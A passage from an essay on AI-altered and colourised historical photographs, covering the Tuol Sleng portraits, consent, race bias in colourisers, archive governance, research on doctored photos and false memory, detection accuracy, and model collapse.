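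Labeling is no substitute for consent, which people can sometimes give while they are alive. The UK's National Holocaust Centre and Museum interviewed 11 survivors and used AI to let visitors put questions to them. One of the survivors, Steven Mendelsson, has since died. CP24 quotes the museum's director, who calls the project respectful and says its rule is to treat the technology as if it were the real person. Mendelsson sat for the interviews, so he had some say in how visitors would meet him. Kraus had no say in how he was presented, although the people who ran the page could have written to him.

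### Harm to relatives

A label such as "colours added in 2021" helps relatives least, because they already know that the picture is wrong. Khva Leang's family objected to the colour, the false name and the missing permission, even though his portrait had no added smile.

A family's request would remove the harm to that family, but an altered portrait can also harm other people. Mu Sochua, a Cambodian politician whose parents disappeared under the regime, had searched for their names in a list of Tuol Sleng's victims without finding them. She told Mydans that the altered portraits of other people's relatives disturbed her so much that she could not sleep. Loughrey said the project began when someone in Cambodia asked for help with a family photograph. Even if that is true, one family's request could not authorize changes to more than a hundred other portraits.

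Distress is a weak objection by itself, because accurate pictures cause it too. An untouched photograph of a prison guard at work might upset his descendants, but that would be a poor reason to hide it. Relatives have a much stronger claim when the picture is also false or serves no purpose that they or the public share.

### Profit from suffering

The BBC traced many of the Holocaust images to a network of creators in Pakistan who earn money through Meta's payments for popular posts. One account claimed to have made $20,000 from social media. A man who works in the same Facebook groups estimated that a page with 300,000 followers could bring in $1,000 a month, and that views from the West were worth eight times as much as views from Asia. He says he makes no Holocaust images himself.

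A perfect label wouldn't answer this objection, because the page would still earn money from pictures of murdered children. But it isn't always wrong to profit from a picture. In the early 1980s, Tran's aunt took the family's two surviving photographs of her parents to a photo shop in California, where a technician coloured them by hand. The technician presumably charged for this, and nobody minded. In 1993 two photographers cleaned and archived 6,000 negatives at Tuol Sleng in return for the right to publish 100 of them in a book, and their work improved the museum's collection.

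Money does more damage by changing how the work is done. Some pages the BBC followed posted more than 50 times a day, which leaves no time to check a birthplace or find a grandson. Jordan Lloyd, the British colouriser, similarly criticised Loughrey, telling Tran that Loughrey had automated his work to post often. The University of Washington's *SEAC-AES Statement about manipulated S-21 images* (2021) argues that Western people and institutions had already long exploited the original portraits in the name of art and humanity. On that view, Vice's claim to "humanize" the prisoners was part of the problem, because it implied that they needed an outsider to do it.

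So a picture can meet all four principles and still be wrong. If an artist adds a smile to a prisoner's face and someone sells the picture without asking the family, labelling the change, documenting it and keeping it reversible would avoid only the first objection. The smile might even pass as minimal intervention if the artist had stated that the purpose was to show the prisoner happy.

### Families who edit their own pictures

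Tran asked why it was acceptable for the technician to colour her grandparents but not for Loughrey to colour the prisoners. Her main answer was that the sisters had consented. They also knew things that Loughrey did not. Tran's aunt remembered the grandmother's clothes, and when Tran asked how the technician had chosen their colour, her aunt replied, "I told them blue".

Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *I'm happy even though it's not real*, studied what people do when they control the edits to their own photographs. They asked 12 adults in Australia, from their twenties to their fifties, to bring three personal photographs each, taken about one, five and ten years earlier. The participants edited these by typing instructions to a generative model, FLUX.1 Kontext. For each photograph they considered four questions: whether they would change it to reflect how they had felt, to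 share it with others, to display it, or to match their memory. They could skip any question, and produced 105 edited pictures in total. Afterwards they rated each edited picture against the original and discussed it in an interview.

All 12 participants cared more about whether a picture matched their impression of the event than whether it was accurate. One woman remembered unbearable heat, but the photograph looked overcast, so she had the model add sunshine. She said, "I'm happy even though it's not real." The few edits to the weather averaged 4.75 on a scale where 3 meant as realistic as the original, because the participants judged realism by what they remembered.

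They were much stricter about changes to people. Edited faces averaged 2.80 for realism, below the originals, and nine of the 12 thought it wrong to change anything that affected a person's identity. One said that an altered face was like "looking at another person". None of them had training in conservation, and most objected to the kind of change Loughrey had made.

Every participant noticed new details or connections while editing the pictures, and eight suggested that such tools could help people with memory problems. But eight also worried that convincing edits might change their own memories. One woman had been photographed in a friend's hat after they swapped hats. She had the model replace it with her own, then realised that she might eventually forget the swap if she kept only the new version. Another edit removed a pier by mistake along with a crowd, and the picture's owner was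 briefly unsure where she had been.

Wu and colleagues note that their sample was small and that people might behave differently at home. The participants had also been present at the events, or at least knew the people in the pictures well. Someone who brightens a photograph of a great-grandmother they never met has no memory of her to match, so they rely on how the model renders the past or how they imagine it. The study therefore gives good support to people who edit their own recent pictures, but less to descendants who edit old ones.

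The study also found a problem relevant to Tuol Sleng. Several participants from Asian backgrounds disliked how the model had made their smiles broad and white-toothed. "It doesn't feel like my own smile," one man said. Tran had similarly objected that Loughrey's smiles reflected a Western wish for cheerful Asian faces. Nobody in the study had asked for a Western smile, and the researchers link the result to training data that over-represents North America and Europe.

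### Race and colourised photographs

Christina Riggs argues in *Past Caring* that colourising reinforces whiteness, meaning the habit of treating white people's experience as everyone's. The argument rests partly on which photographs people choose to colourise. Riggs looked at the 88 pictures posted in April 2024 on r/Colorization, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. Two showed people of colour, one of them the boxer Muhammad Ali and the other an African-American family working in a field. Only three pictures came from outside the United States and western Europe.

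Riggs also finds that skilled colourisers bring out freckles, moles and rosy tones in white faces, while darker skin often comes out flat and uniform. Some of this difference comes from the original photographs, because manufacturers made early film to suit light skin. Colour choices can also hide a person's identity. The mother in Dorothea Lange's photograph "Migrant Mother" was Native American, but many colourised versions don't mention this and usually show her children as blond and blue-eyed.

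Another example is an 1863 studio portrait of Isaac and Rosa, two children freed from slavery in New Orleans. Abolitionists sold the portrait to raise money for schools. A Reddit user cropped it, removed the caption and gave Rosa white skin and blue eyes. The altered version became one of the most popular posts on Reddit's two leading colourising forums. Commenters discussed slavery and sexual violence at length, and some told stories of their own mixed-race families, but none mentioned Isaac.

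The figures cover one forum in one month, and Riggs does not compare them with what the archives had available, so they can't show how much of the imbalance comes from the colourisers themselves. Colour can also draw attention to neglected people, as the comments about Rosa suggest. When Marina Amaral coloured portraits of enslaved and free African-Brazilians from the 1860s, the response was overwhelmingly positive, including from some people who said they were descended from slaves. Riggs's broader claim, that the empathy these pictures produce mainly serves white viewers, is an interpretation that a count of posts can't settle. But the finding about selection is hard to dismiss, and labels can't fix the imbalance. The set would have been almost entirely white even if all 88 pictures had been perfectly labelled and every family had given permission.

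Automatic tools may add to the imbalance. DeOldify, the colouriser that Hu Wengu used on the Beijing footage, was trained on ImageNet, millions of internet pictures collected by researchers in the United States. Riggs points out that these include selfies, holiday snaps and advertisements, and that some of the labels for people were racist or sexist. Riggs did not measure how this affects the skin tones DeOldify produces, but training data can skew a model's colours in general. Suppose an overexposed print shows a face in a light grey that could be either pale or brown skin, and nine in ten of the training faces with that grey were pale. A model that always picks the likelier colour will make every such face pale, so it will be wrong about ten sitters in 100, all of them people with brown skin.

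An archive that tests a colouriser should therefore measure errors separately for different groups of sitters. In this example, the tool failed for everyone in one group, which an archive could not tell from the overall accuracy of 90 percent.

### Who decides

The conservation codes have started to give the people connected with an object more say. AIC's 2025 draft moves towards what the profession calls people-centred practice, and decisions reached with stakeholders can override the usual rules. Relatives could stop an archive from colouring a portrait, or ask for colour that a conservator would normally refuse to add. The draft still forbids knowingly falsifying an item's cultural significance, so a conservator who followed it probably could not add a smile to a prison portrait, whoever asked.

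ICOM's 2026 code has a firmer rule for Indigenous heritage, requiring free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody has pressured the community, prior if the museum asks before it starts, and informed if people understand what they are agreeing to. For a colourised portrait of an ancestor, the museum would have to explain that the AI-generated skin tone is a guess and that nobody can withdraw the picture once it is online. It should also mention the upload, because many commercial services train their models on customers' pictures, as Wu and colleagues point out. Offering to delete the picture after a complaint would not satisfy the requirement for prior consent. The rule covers only Indigenous heritage, so it would not have protected the portraits from Tuol Sleng or Auschwitz.

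Lise Jaillant, Matthew Kidd and Lingjia Zhao make a broader proposal for colonial photographs, many of which show violence, nudity or coercion. *New article on AI and sensitive colonial archives* (Zhao, 2026) summarises their work, which draws on 15 interviews with staff of museums, libraries and archives in Britain and continental Europe, and a test of image-recognition software on 20 photographs from France's overseas archives. They would let AI pick out pictures that may be sensitive and draft descriptions of them. Staff would then review the results, label any machine-written text, and consult the source communities, meaning the people in the photographs and their descendants. In a passage quoted in DHNow's *Should sensitive archival images be shown?* (2026), they insist that "archivists and communities retain authority over what is surfaced" and how it is described.

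People have good reason to stay in charge of the descriptions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *'We can see a savage'* reports on 3,800 captions that the image generator Midjourney produced for photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions that put colonised people on display. More than half of the captions ignored or oversimplified the cultures of the people shown, and about 42 percent reduced them to crude ethnic types.

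The proposal covers showing and describing photographs but not altering them. The argument applies at least as strongly to alteration, since a community that may decide whether anyone sees an ancestor's picture should surely have a say before someone changes the ancestor's face. But the 15 interviews were with professionals, so they are better evidence of what institutions would accept than of what communities want.

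Giving communities authority has drawbacks. Finding the right people takes staff time, and a cautious archive may keep difficult photographs out of sight. Dentler, Jaillant and colleagues report in *Sensitivity and Access* that much of the most sensitive colonial material is still undigitised or hard to find, which also keeps it from descendants who might want to see it.

It can also be unclear who speaks for a community. In the Tuol Sleng case, the culture ministry described the museum as the lawful owner and custodian of the photographs. A Cambodian museum in Chicago called survivors and their families the "stewards" of that history. All of them wanted Loughrey's pictures taken down, so nobody had to decide whose authority came first. They might disagree next time, for instance if a survivor wanted to make an altered portrait of his wife and the ministry refused. Ownership is an uncertain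 guide in such a dispute, because a Cambodian government took the photographs in the first place.

An archive could handle much of this by treating private and public copies differently. If a family asks for a brighter or coloured version of a relative's portrait, the archive can make one, mark it as altered and give it to them. Publishing that version needs a stronger reason because it affects other people. If the picture was taken under coercion, the archive should ask survivors' groups as well as the family before publishing. There is nobody to ask about the unknown woman in the 1910 portrait, so the archive has to decide on her behalf. It can at least avoid changing her face in ways she might not have recognised.

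## Effects on what societies know and believe about the past

If an archive alters a 1910 portrait of an unknown woman, no relative is likely to complain. But strangers can still learn something false from the picture, such as that women of her time wore a certain shade of green, and repeat it in a caption or a school project. This harms collective epistemics, meaning how a society forms, checks and corrects its shared beliefs.

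Correcting a mistake about a historical record depends on what the record still shows. Viewers of Hu Wengu's Beijing film could tell that his date was wrong only because the footage showed men wearing the queue, a long plait. If the software had smoothed the plaits away, nobody would have had a reason to question the date.

### The argument for wider harm

The case that AI alteration damages shared knowledge has four steps:

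1. Records let people check testimony against something that does not depend on a witness's memory or honesty.
2. When people alter records without marking them, each record tells us less about what happened.
3. Viewers cannot reliably spot the alterations.
4. Viewers therefore lose trust in genuine records as well as altered ones.

Records can check testimony. A veteran may misremember a badge after sixty years, and a photograph from the time can correct him because his later beliefs could not change what the camera recorded. But someone chose where to point the camera and wrote the caption, so the check is never completely independent of people.

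### What unmarked alteration costs

The loss of information can be worked out in numbers. Take a genealogist who wants to know whether a woman in an old photograph wore a wedding ring. When there was a ring, it shows in 90 percent of photographs, and in the rest a fold of cloth or a blur hides it. When there was no ring, something that looks like one, such as a glint or a scratch, shows in 5 percent. The genealogist starts from even odds. Among 100 photographs of women with rings and 100 of women without, 95 show a ring, and 90 of those are right:

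90 / (90 + 5) = 95%

Now a sharpening tool adds a ring to 20 percent of the pictures that lack one. In the first group, 10 pictures showed no ring, and the tool adds one to 2 of them. In the second group it adds one to 19 of 95. The rates become 92 percent and 24 percent, and the same sum gives

92 / (92 + 24) = 79%

Marking the altered pictures restores the lost confidence, because the genealogist can set them aside:

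| Pictures to which the tool added a ring | Unmarked pictures showing a ring, women with rings | Unmarked pictures showing a ring, women without | Confidence on seeing a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 20%, none marked | 92 | 24 | 79% |
| 20%, half marked | 91 | 14.5 | 86% |
| 20%, all marked | 90 | 5 | 95% |

A second photograph also helps. If two independent photographs of the woman both show a ring, confidence returns to about 94 percent, even with no marks. But if the same tool sharpened both and tends to add rings to women her age, the second adds much less.

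This assumes that the genealogist knows how often the tool adds rings. One who has never heard of the tool will remain 95 percent confident but be wrong roughly a fifth of the time. One who has read alarming articles about it may guess that it adds rings to 60 percent of pictures. That genealogist's confidence falls to 61 percent, even for a photograph from an archive that has never used the tool. Unmarked alteration can therefore make some people too trusting and others too suspicious.

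The rates here are invented, but an archive could measure real ones in a trial on its own intact photographs.

### Doctored photographs and memory

Long before generative AI, psychologists tested whether altered pictures change beliefs about public events. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed Italians photographs of the 1989 protest in Tiananmen Square and a 2003 protest in Rome against the Iraq war. Some participants saw the originals. Others saw versions in which the researchers had added crowds on both sides of the tanks in Beijing, or police and aggressive-looking demonstrators among the peaceful marchers in Rome.

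According to a teaching summary of the study, *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, the researchers altered the pictures with a consumer photo program and tested 187 students, then 112 people aged 50 to 84. Students who saw the doctored Beijing picture gave higher estimates of the crowd but did not rate the event as more violent. The Rome picture had a larger effect. Among students, 67 percent of those who saw the doctored version said that people had been injured, compared with 34 percent of those who saw the original. In the older group, people who saw the doctored picture were also less willing to join a similar demonstration.

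Three later experiments support part of this. Nash reports them in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, which tested 594 British adults on the 2012 Olympic torch relay and the 2011 royal wedding. Some participants saw a genuine photograph, others saw a convincing fake with protesters and extra police, and a third group saw an obvious fake. In one experiment the obvious fake was labelled as Photoshopped, and in the others it was deliberately edited badly, with a police motorcycle missing its front wheel.

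Convincing fakes raised estimates of the number of protesters by 0.70 standard deviations. This means a random person who had seen the fake would give a higher estimate than a random person who had seen the genuine picture about 69 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Obvious fakes raised estimates by 0.50 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 64 percent. The difference between the two kinds of fake was not quite statistically significant.

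Most other beliefs hardly changed. Nash found significant differences in 8 of 28 tests, compared with 16 of 27 for Sacchi and colleagues, and the fakes had no clear effect on whether people would attend a similar event. Altered pictures seem much better at making people believe the details they show than at changing their politics. However, people's politics may affect which details they accept. Nash describes an American study by Frenda and colleagues (2013) in which nearly half the participants said they remembered fabricated public events after seeing doctored photographs of them, especially when the events suited their political views.

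AI makes altered pictures quick to produce. In *Seeing is Deceiving?*, Scholz and Weidmann (2025) used a generative model to enlarge or shrink the crowds in social-media pictures of protests. Participants' estimates of crowd size rose or fell accordingly.

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment for altered archive pictures. In it, 200 Americans looked through 24 images for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then viewed a second set of visuals. In two of the four groups, AI had edited 12 of the 24 images, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The researchers then asked participants what the originals had shown.

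| Second set | False memories, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The original images again | 2.27 |
| AI videos made from the originals | 2.84 |
| AI-edited images | 3.77 |
| AI videos made from the edited images | 4.64 |

People in the last group were also more confident in their false memories, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 in the first group. The pattern was the same for the four edited pictures that were documentary or archival. A label saying that AI had enhanced the pictures did not prevent the effect. Animating an unedited picture made much less difference than editing it, which is mildly reassuring for families who animate old portraits, although a tool that animates a face has to invent some of its expressions.

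These participants had seen the true picture minutes earlier, so the experiment applies to someone who knows an archive's photograph and then sees an altered copy. Most people who see an altered historical picture have never seen the original, so they have no memory of it to distort, and the altered version may become what they know about the event.

These experiments don't show how long such beliefs last, because Sacchi, Nash and Pataranutaporn and their colleagues all questioned people within minutes of showing them the pictures. A false detail might fade within a week, or it might grow stronger, since people see popular pictures many times. In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) showed participants genuine and AI-generated images, then later showed them some of the same images mixed with new ones. Tel Aviv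 University's *Seeing Is Believing?* reports that the repeated images seemed more credible, including those made by AI.

Outside the laboratory, people also argue, read books and hear from teachers. If two thirds of a class think people were injured at a peaceful march, one well-informed student may correct them. A study of lasting public belief would have to follow people for months, let them talk to each other, and test whether corrections reach them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call for research on how long the false memories last and how to correct them.

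### Can viewers spot AI pictures?

How well people can spot AI-generated pictures depends heavily on which model made them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people to tell real portraits from ones generated by models available in July 2025. They got 85.2 percent right on average. Older people did worse, particularly on phones, where accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age. At that rate, a 65-year-old would score about 24 points lower than a 25-year-old.

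Images from newer AI models are harder to detect. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested how well 136 people could spot AI-generated images of the kind used in civil disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Overall accuracy was 64.8 percent. Participants identified 93 percent of images from the easiest of six generators, but only 48.5 percent of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, which is no better than guessing.

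Other tests gave similar or lower figures. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues collected about 287,000 judgements from an online quiz, of which 62 percent were correct. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 users scored 54 percent on difficult cases. They needed more than ten seconds per picture to do meaningfully better than chance, far longer than most people spend on one in a social-media feed.

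AI models can't yet reliably detect generated pictures. The four that Tan and colleagues tested never rejected a genuine photograph, but on average they caught only 5.9 percent of the pictures made by Gemini. If a picture is equally likely to be genuine or from Gemini, a verdict of "real" from such a model raises the probability that it is genuine only from 50 to about 52 percent. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may perform better, but the generators have improved too.

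These tests mostly used modern scenes and pictures that AI had made from scratch. An altered historical photograph is probably harder to recognise because most of it is genuine and viewers expect old pictures to have flaws. Specialists have an advantage. In October 2024 the colouriser Marina Amaral and the historian Jo Hedwig Teeuwisse told the news agency AFP (*Fake AI history photos cloud the past*) that they could still spot fake historical pictures by eye. They relied partly on glitches such as extra fingers, which newer models produce less often.

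### Genuine photographs taken for fakes

People in Tan and colleagues' test also mistook 35.8 percent of the genuine photographs for fakes. The figure was 51.3 percent for genuine receipts and lists, the category most like an archive's papers.

At those rates, viewers would reject far more genuine pictures than fakes in a collection where fakes are rare. If 950 of 1,000 photographs were genuine, they would reject about 340 genuine ones and 33 fakes, so nine in ten of the pictures they rejected would be genuine. The test probably made people more suspicious than usual, because half the pictures were synthetic and people knew that some might be.

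Warning people that pictures may be AI-generated can make them doubt real ones. PsyPost describes an experiment in which participants first rated real photographs of faces. When the researchers then said that some of the pictures might be AI-generated, many participants changed their minds and decided that some of the faces were fake. Such doubt also changes how people respond to a picture. Mitrevska and colleagues cite a study that showed people real photographs and described some as AI-generated. When viewers believed that a smile was AI-generated, their early emotional response to it largely disappeared. A visitor who wrongly thinks that a prisoner's portrait is AI-generated may well feel less on seeing it.

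People have rejected genuine photographs during political disputes. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025) describes one case from the war that began with Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. An online detector classified a photograph of a child's burnt body as AI-generated, and an altered version with a dog in place of the body appeared on the forum 4chan. Al Jazeera then published an article accusing the Israeli side of lying. A forensic analysis found that the photograph was real and that someone had made the dog image from it.

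In the other case, an Israeli journalist used an upscaling tool to enlarge genuine low-resolution photographs of Hamas leaders living in comfort, apparently just to make them clearer. When he posted the results, commenters accused him of sharing AI fakes because the tool had made the pictures look synthetic. An archive that publishes a sharpened photograph of a disputed event takes the same risk, and the safest defence is to publish the unaltered scan beside it.

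People can also exploit doubt by dismissing true evidence against them as fake, and researchers call the benefit they gain the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 Americans learned about real political scandals. Some then read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. According to Brookings, the false claim reduced opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points when people had read about the scandal. It made no significant difference when they had watched a video of it, and it did not lower trust in the media. In one experiment, a fact-check cancelled out the politician's gain.

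The video result suggests that recordings still had some of their old authority when the researchers ran these experiments, though Brookings adds that false claims of deepfakes might work better as people learn more about the technology. For historical records, there is good evidence that people sometimes doubt individual genuine pictures, but no evidence of a general fall in trust. Nobody seems to have measured trust in archives' photographs repeatedly as generative AI spread.

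### Does trust depend on the camera?

Philosophers disagree about how much a society loses if convincing fakes become common. Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings support testimony in two ways. They can correct a false account of an event, and people who know that a recording may exist have a reason to be accurate. Rini fears that deepfakes will weaken both.

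In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Don Fallis (2021) argues that a video carries information about an event if viewers are more likely to see such a video when the event happened than when it did not. Convincing fakes narrow this difference, so even a genuine video carries less information. The invented wedding rings likewise reduced the information in the genealogist's photographs.

Recordings from 1910 can still discourage people from making false claims about the past, even though the witnesses they once helped keep honest are dead. For example, a government that wants to deny a massacre has to consider the photographs in other countries' archives.

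Joshua Habgood-Coote argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that such fears rest on a misunderstanding of why people could rely on photographs. Fakes are almost as old as photography. In his view, photographs were good evidence where photographers, editors and others followed shared rules for making and using them, and held each other to those rules. Because trust always depended on these social practices and not on the camera alone, he thinks the sensible response to deepfakes is to maintain and adapt the practices.

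The case of the Tuol Sleng portraits supports Habgood-Coote's argument, because people checked the museum's originals and exposed the smiles that Matt Loughrey had added. Similarly, the judge in *Puloka* did not have to detect alterations in the enhanced video, because the court had rules of evidence and the bystander's original recording.

Rini and Fallis could answer that these practices developed when a convincing fake took skill and time. People checked Loughrey's pictures because a well-known magazine had published them and the museum had catalogued the originals. Few people would check thousands of pictures from anonymous pages, whose owners follow no editor's rules. The practices may also depend on the camera more than Habgood-Coote allows, since an editor who demands to see the negative relies on negatives being hard to fake.

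Habgood-Coote could reply that the anonymous pages show a correctable failure by the platforms that pay them. Predictions of collapse may also make matters worse, since a simple warning led people to doubt real faces. Historians routinely compare sources, which recovers much of the information Fallis expects us to lose, as the second photograph of the wedding ring did.

Which side is more convincing depends on how people come across a picture. A researcher who finds a photograph in an archive's catalogue, with its provenance and an unaltered scan, can rely on the practices that Habgood-Coote describes. Someone who sees the same photograph in a feed, with no source, has little except the picture to judge by, so Fallis's analysis fits that case better. Many people now see historical photographs mainly in feeds, without a source.

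### The German memorials' open letter

German memorial sites have argued that both kinds of damage are already happening. Signatories of the January 2026 open letter from Gedenkstätten Hamburg and others include the memorials at Dachau, Buchenwald and Bergen-Belsen, the Arolsen Archives and the Jewish Museum Berlin. The letter concerns invented scenes like those that troubled the Auschwitz Museum, such as reunions between prisoners and their liberators, or children crying behind barbed wire. The signatories attribute some of these scenes to content farms seeking clicks and advertising money, and others to people who want to blur the roles of victims and perpetrators.

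The signatories ask platforms to:

- act against AI content that distorts history without waiting for users to report it
- let users report such content as misinformation
- stop accounts that spread it from earning money
- label all AI-generated content, and remove it if the label is missing
- work with memorials, archives and experts to detect Holocaust misinformation.

Iris Groschek, who works at memorial sites in Hamburg, says in CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026) that some websites were posting AI-generated Holocaust content once a minute. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation for the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, points to pictures of well-fed prisoners that suggest the camps were not so bad.

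The evidence for effects on viewers is weaker. The memorials claim in their letter that people increasingly question even authentic documents, but they give no figures. Wagner has seen the results of trivialising or denying the Holocaust in the attitudes of some young visitors, particularly from rural parts of eastern Germany where, he says, far-right thinking has become dominant. Those visitors could have picked up their views from family, friends or political groups, so their attitudes don't show what effect AI pictures had. The experiments on doubt make the memorials' claim plausible, but the memorials haven't demonstrated it.

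By late January, Groschek said, none of the American companies, including Meta, had replied. TikTok had answered that it wanted to stop the accounts from earning money and introduce "automated verification". Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported labelling the images, removing them when necessary, and preventing people from profiting from them.

Of the five demands, stopping the payments is probably the most useful against content farms, because it removes their reason to post. It would do little against someone who makes pictures of well-fed prisoners out of conviction. The memorials need platforms to find those pictures and act on them, which is harder to automate because a false picture of a camp can look much like a genuine one.

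### Generated history in search results and training data

Search engines and chatbots can spread a false picture far beyond the page where it first appeared. Reporters have documented several cases, including the selfie that topped Google's results for "tank man" and the fake photograph of Welles Crowther that chatbots identified as real. Amaral told AFP that generated historical pictures often show events from before photography, or moments with few records. In those cases a search may find no genuine picture to contradict the false one.

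Meier describes an online community that makes pictures of invented historical events as art, including an earthquake that supposedly struck the Pacific coast of North America in 2001. Meier warns that an authoritarian government could use the same methods to rewrite its country's past and prepare its people for war, but gives no example of a government that has done so with generated photographs.

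The effect on AI training data is a concern but is only partly documented. Developers collect many of their training pictures from the web, where altered photographs now appear beside genuine ones, so some altered photographs have almost certainly entered the training data. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies seldom publish full lists of what they used.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed what could happen if generated material became dominant. They trained each new version of a language model on text that the previous version had written. Rare material disappeared first, and the output became steadily worse. By the ninth round, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits.

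With old portraits, the same process could make the past look less varied than it was without producing anything so absurd. If 60 of every 100 sitters had brown eyes, a colouriser that always picks the likeliest colour would give all 100 brown eyes. If the next model's training portraits were half true colour photographs and half colourised ones, 80 in 100 would show brown eyes. That model would learn that other colours were half as common as they really were, and its pictures might then be used to train another model.

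Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models did not collapse when generated material supplemented the original data instead of replacing it. For historical pictures, the original data include archives' unaltered scans. The University of Virginia's protocol refuses most general-purpose commercial models access to its collections, for good reasons of consent and control. But if many archives do the same, those models will learn what the past looked like from whatever copies are on the web, including altered ones.
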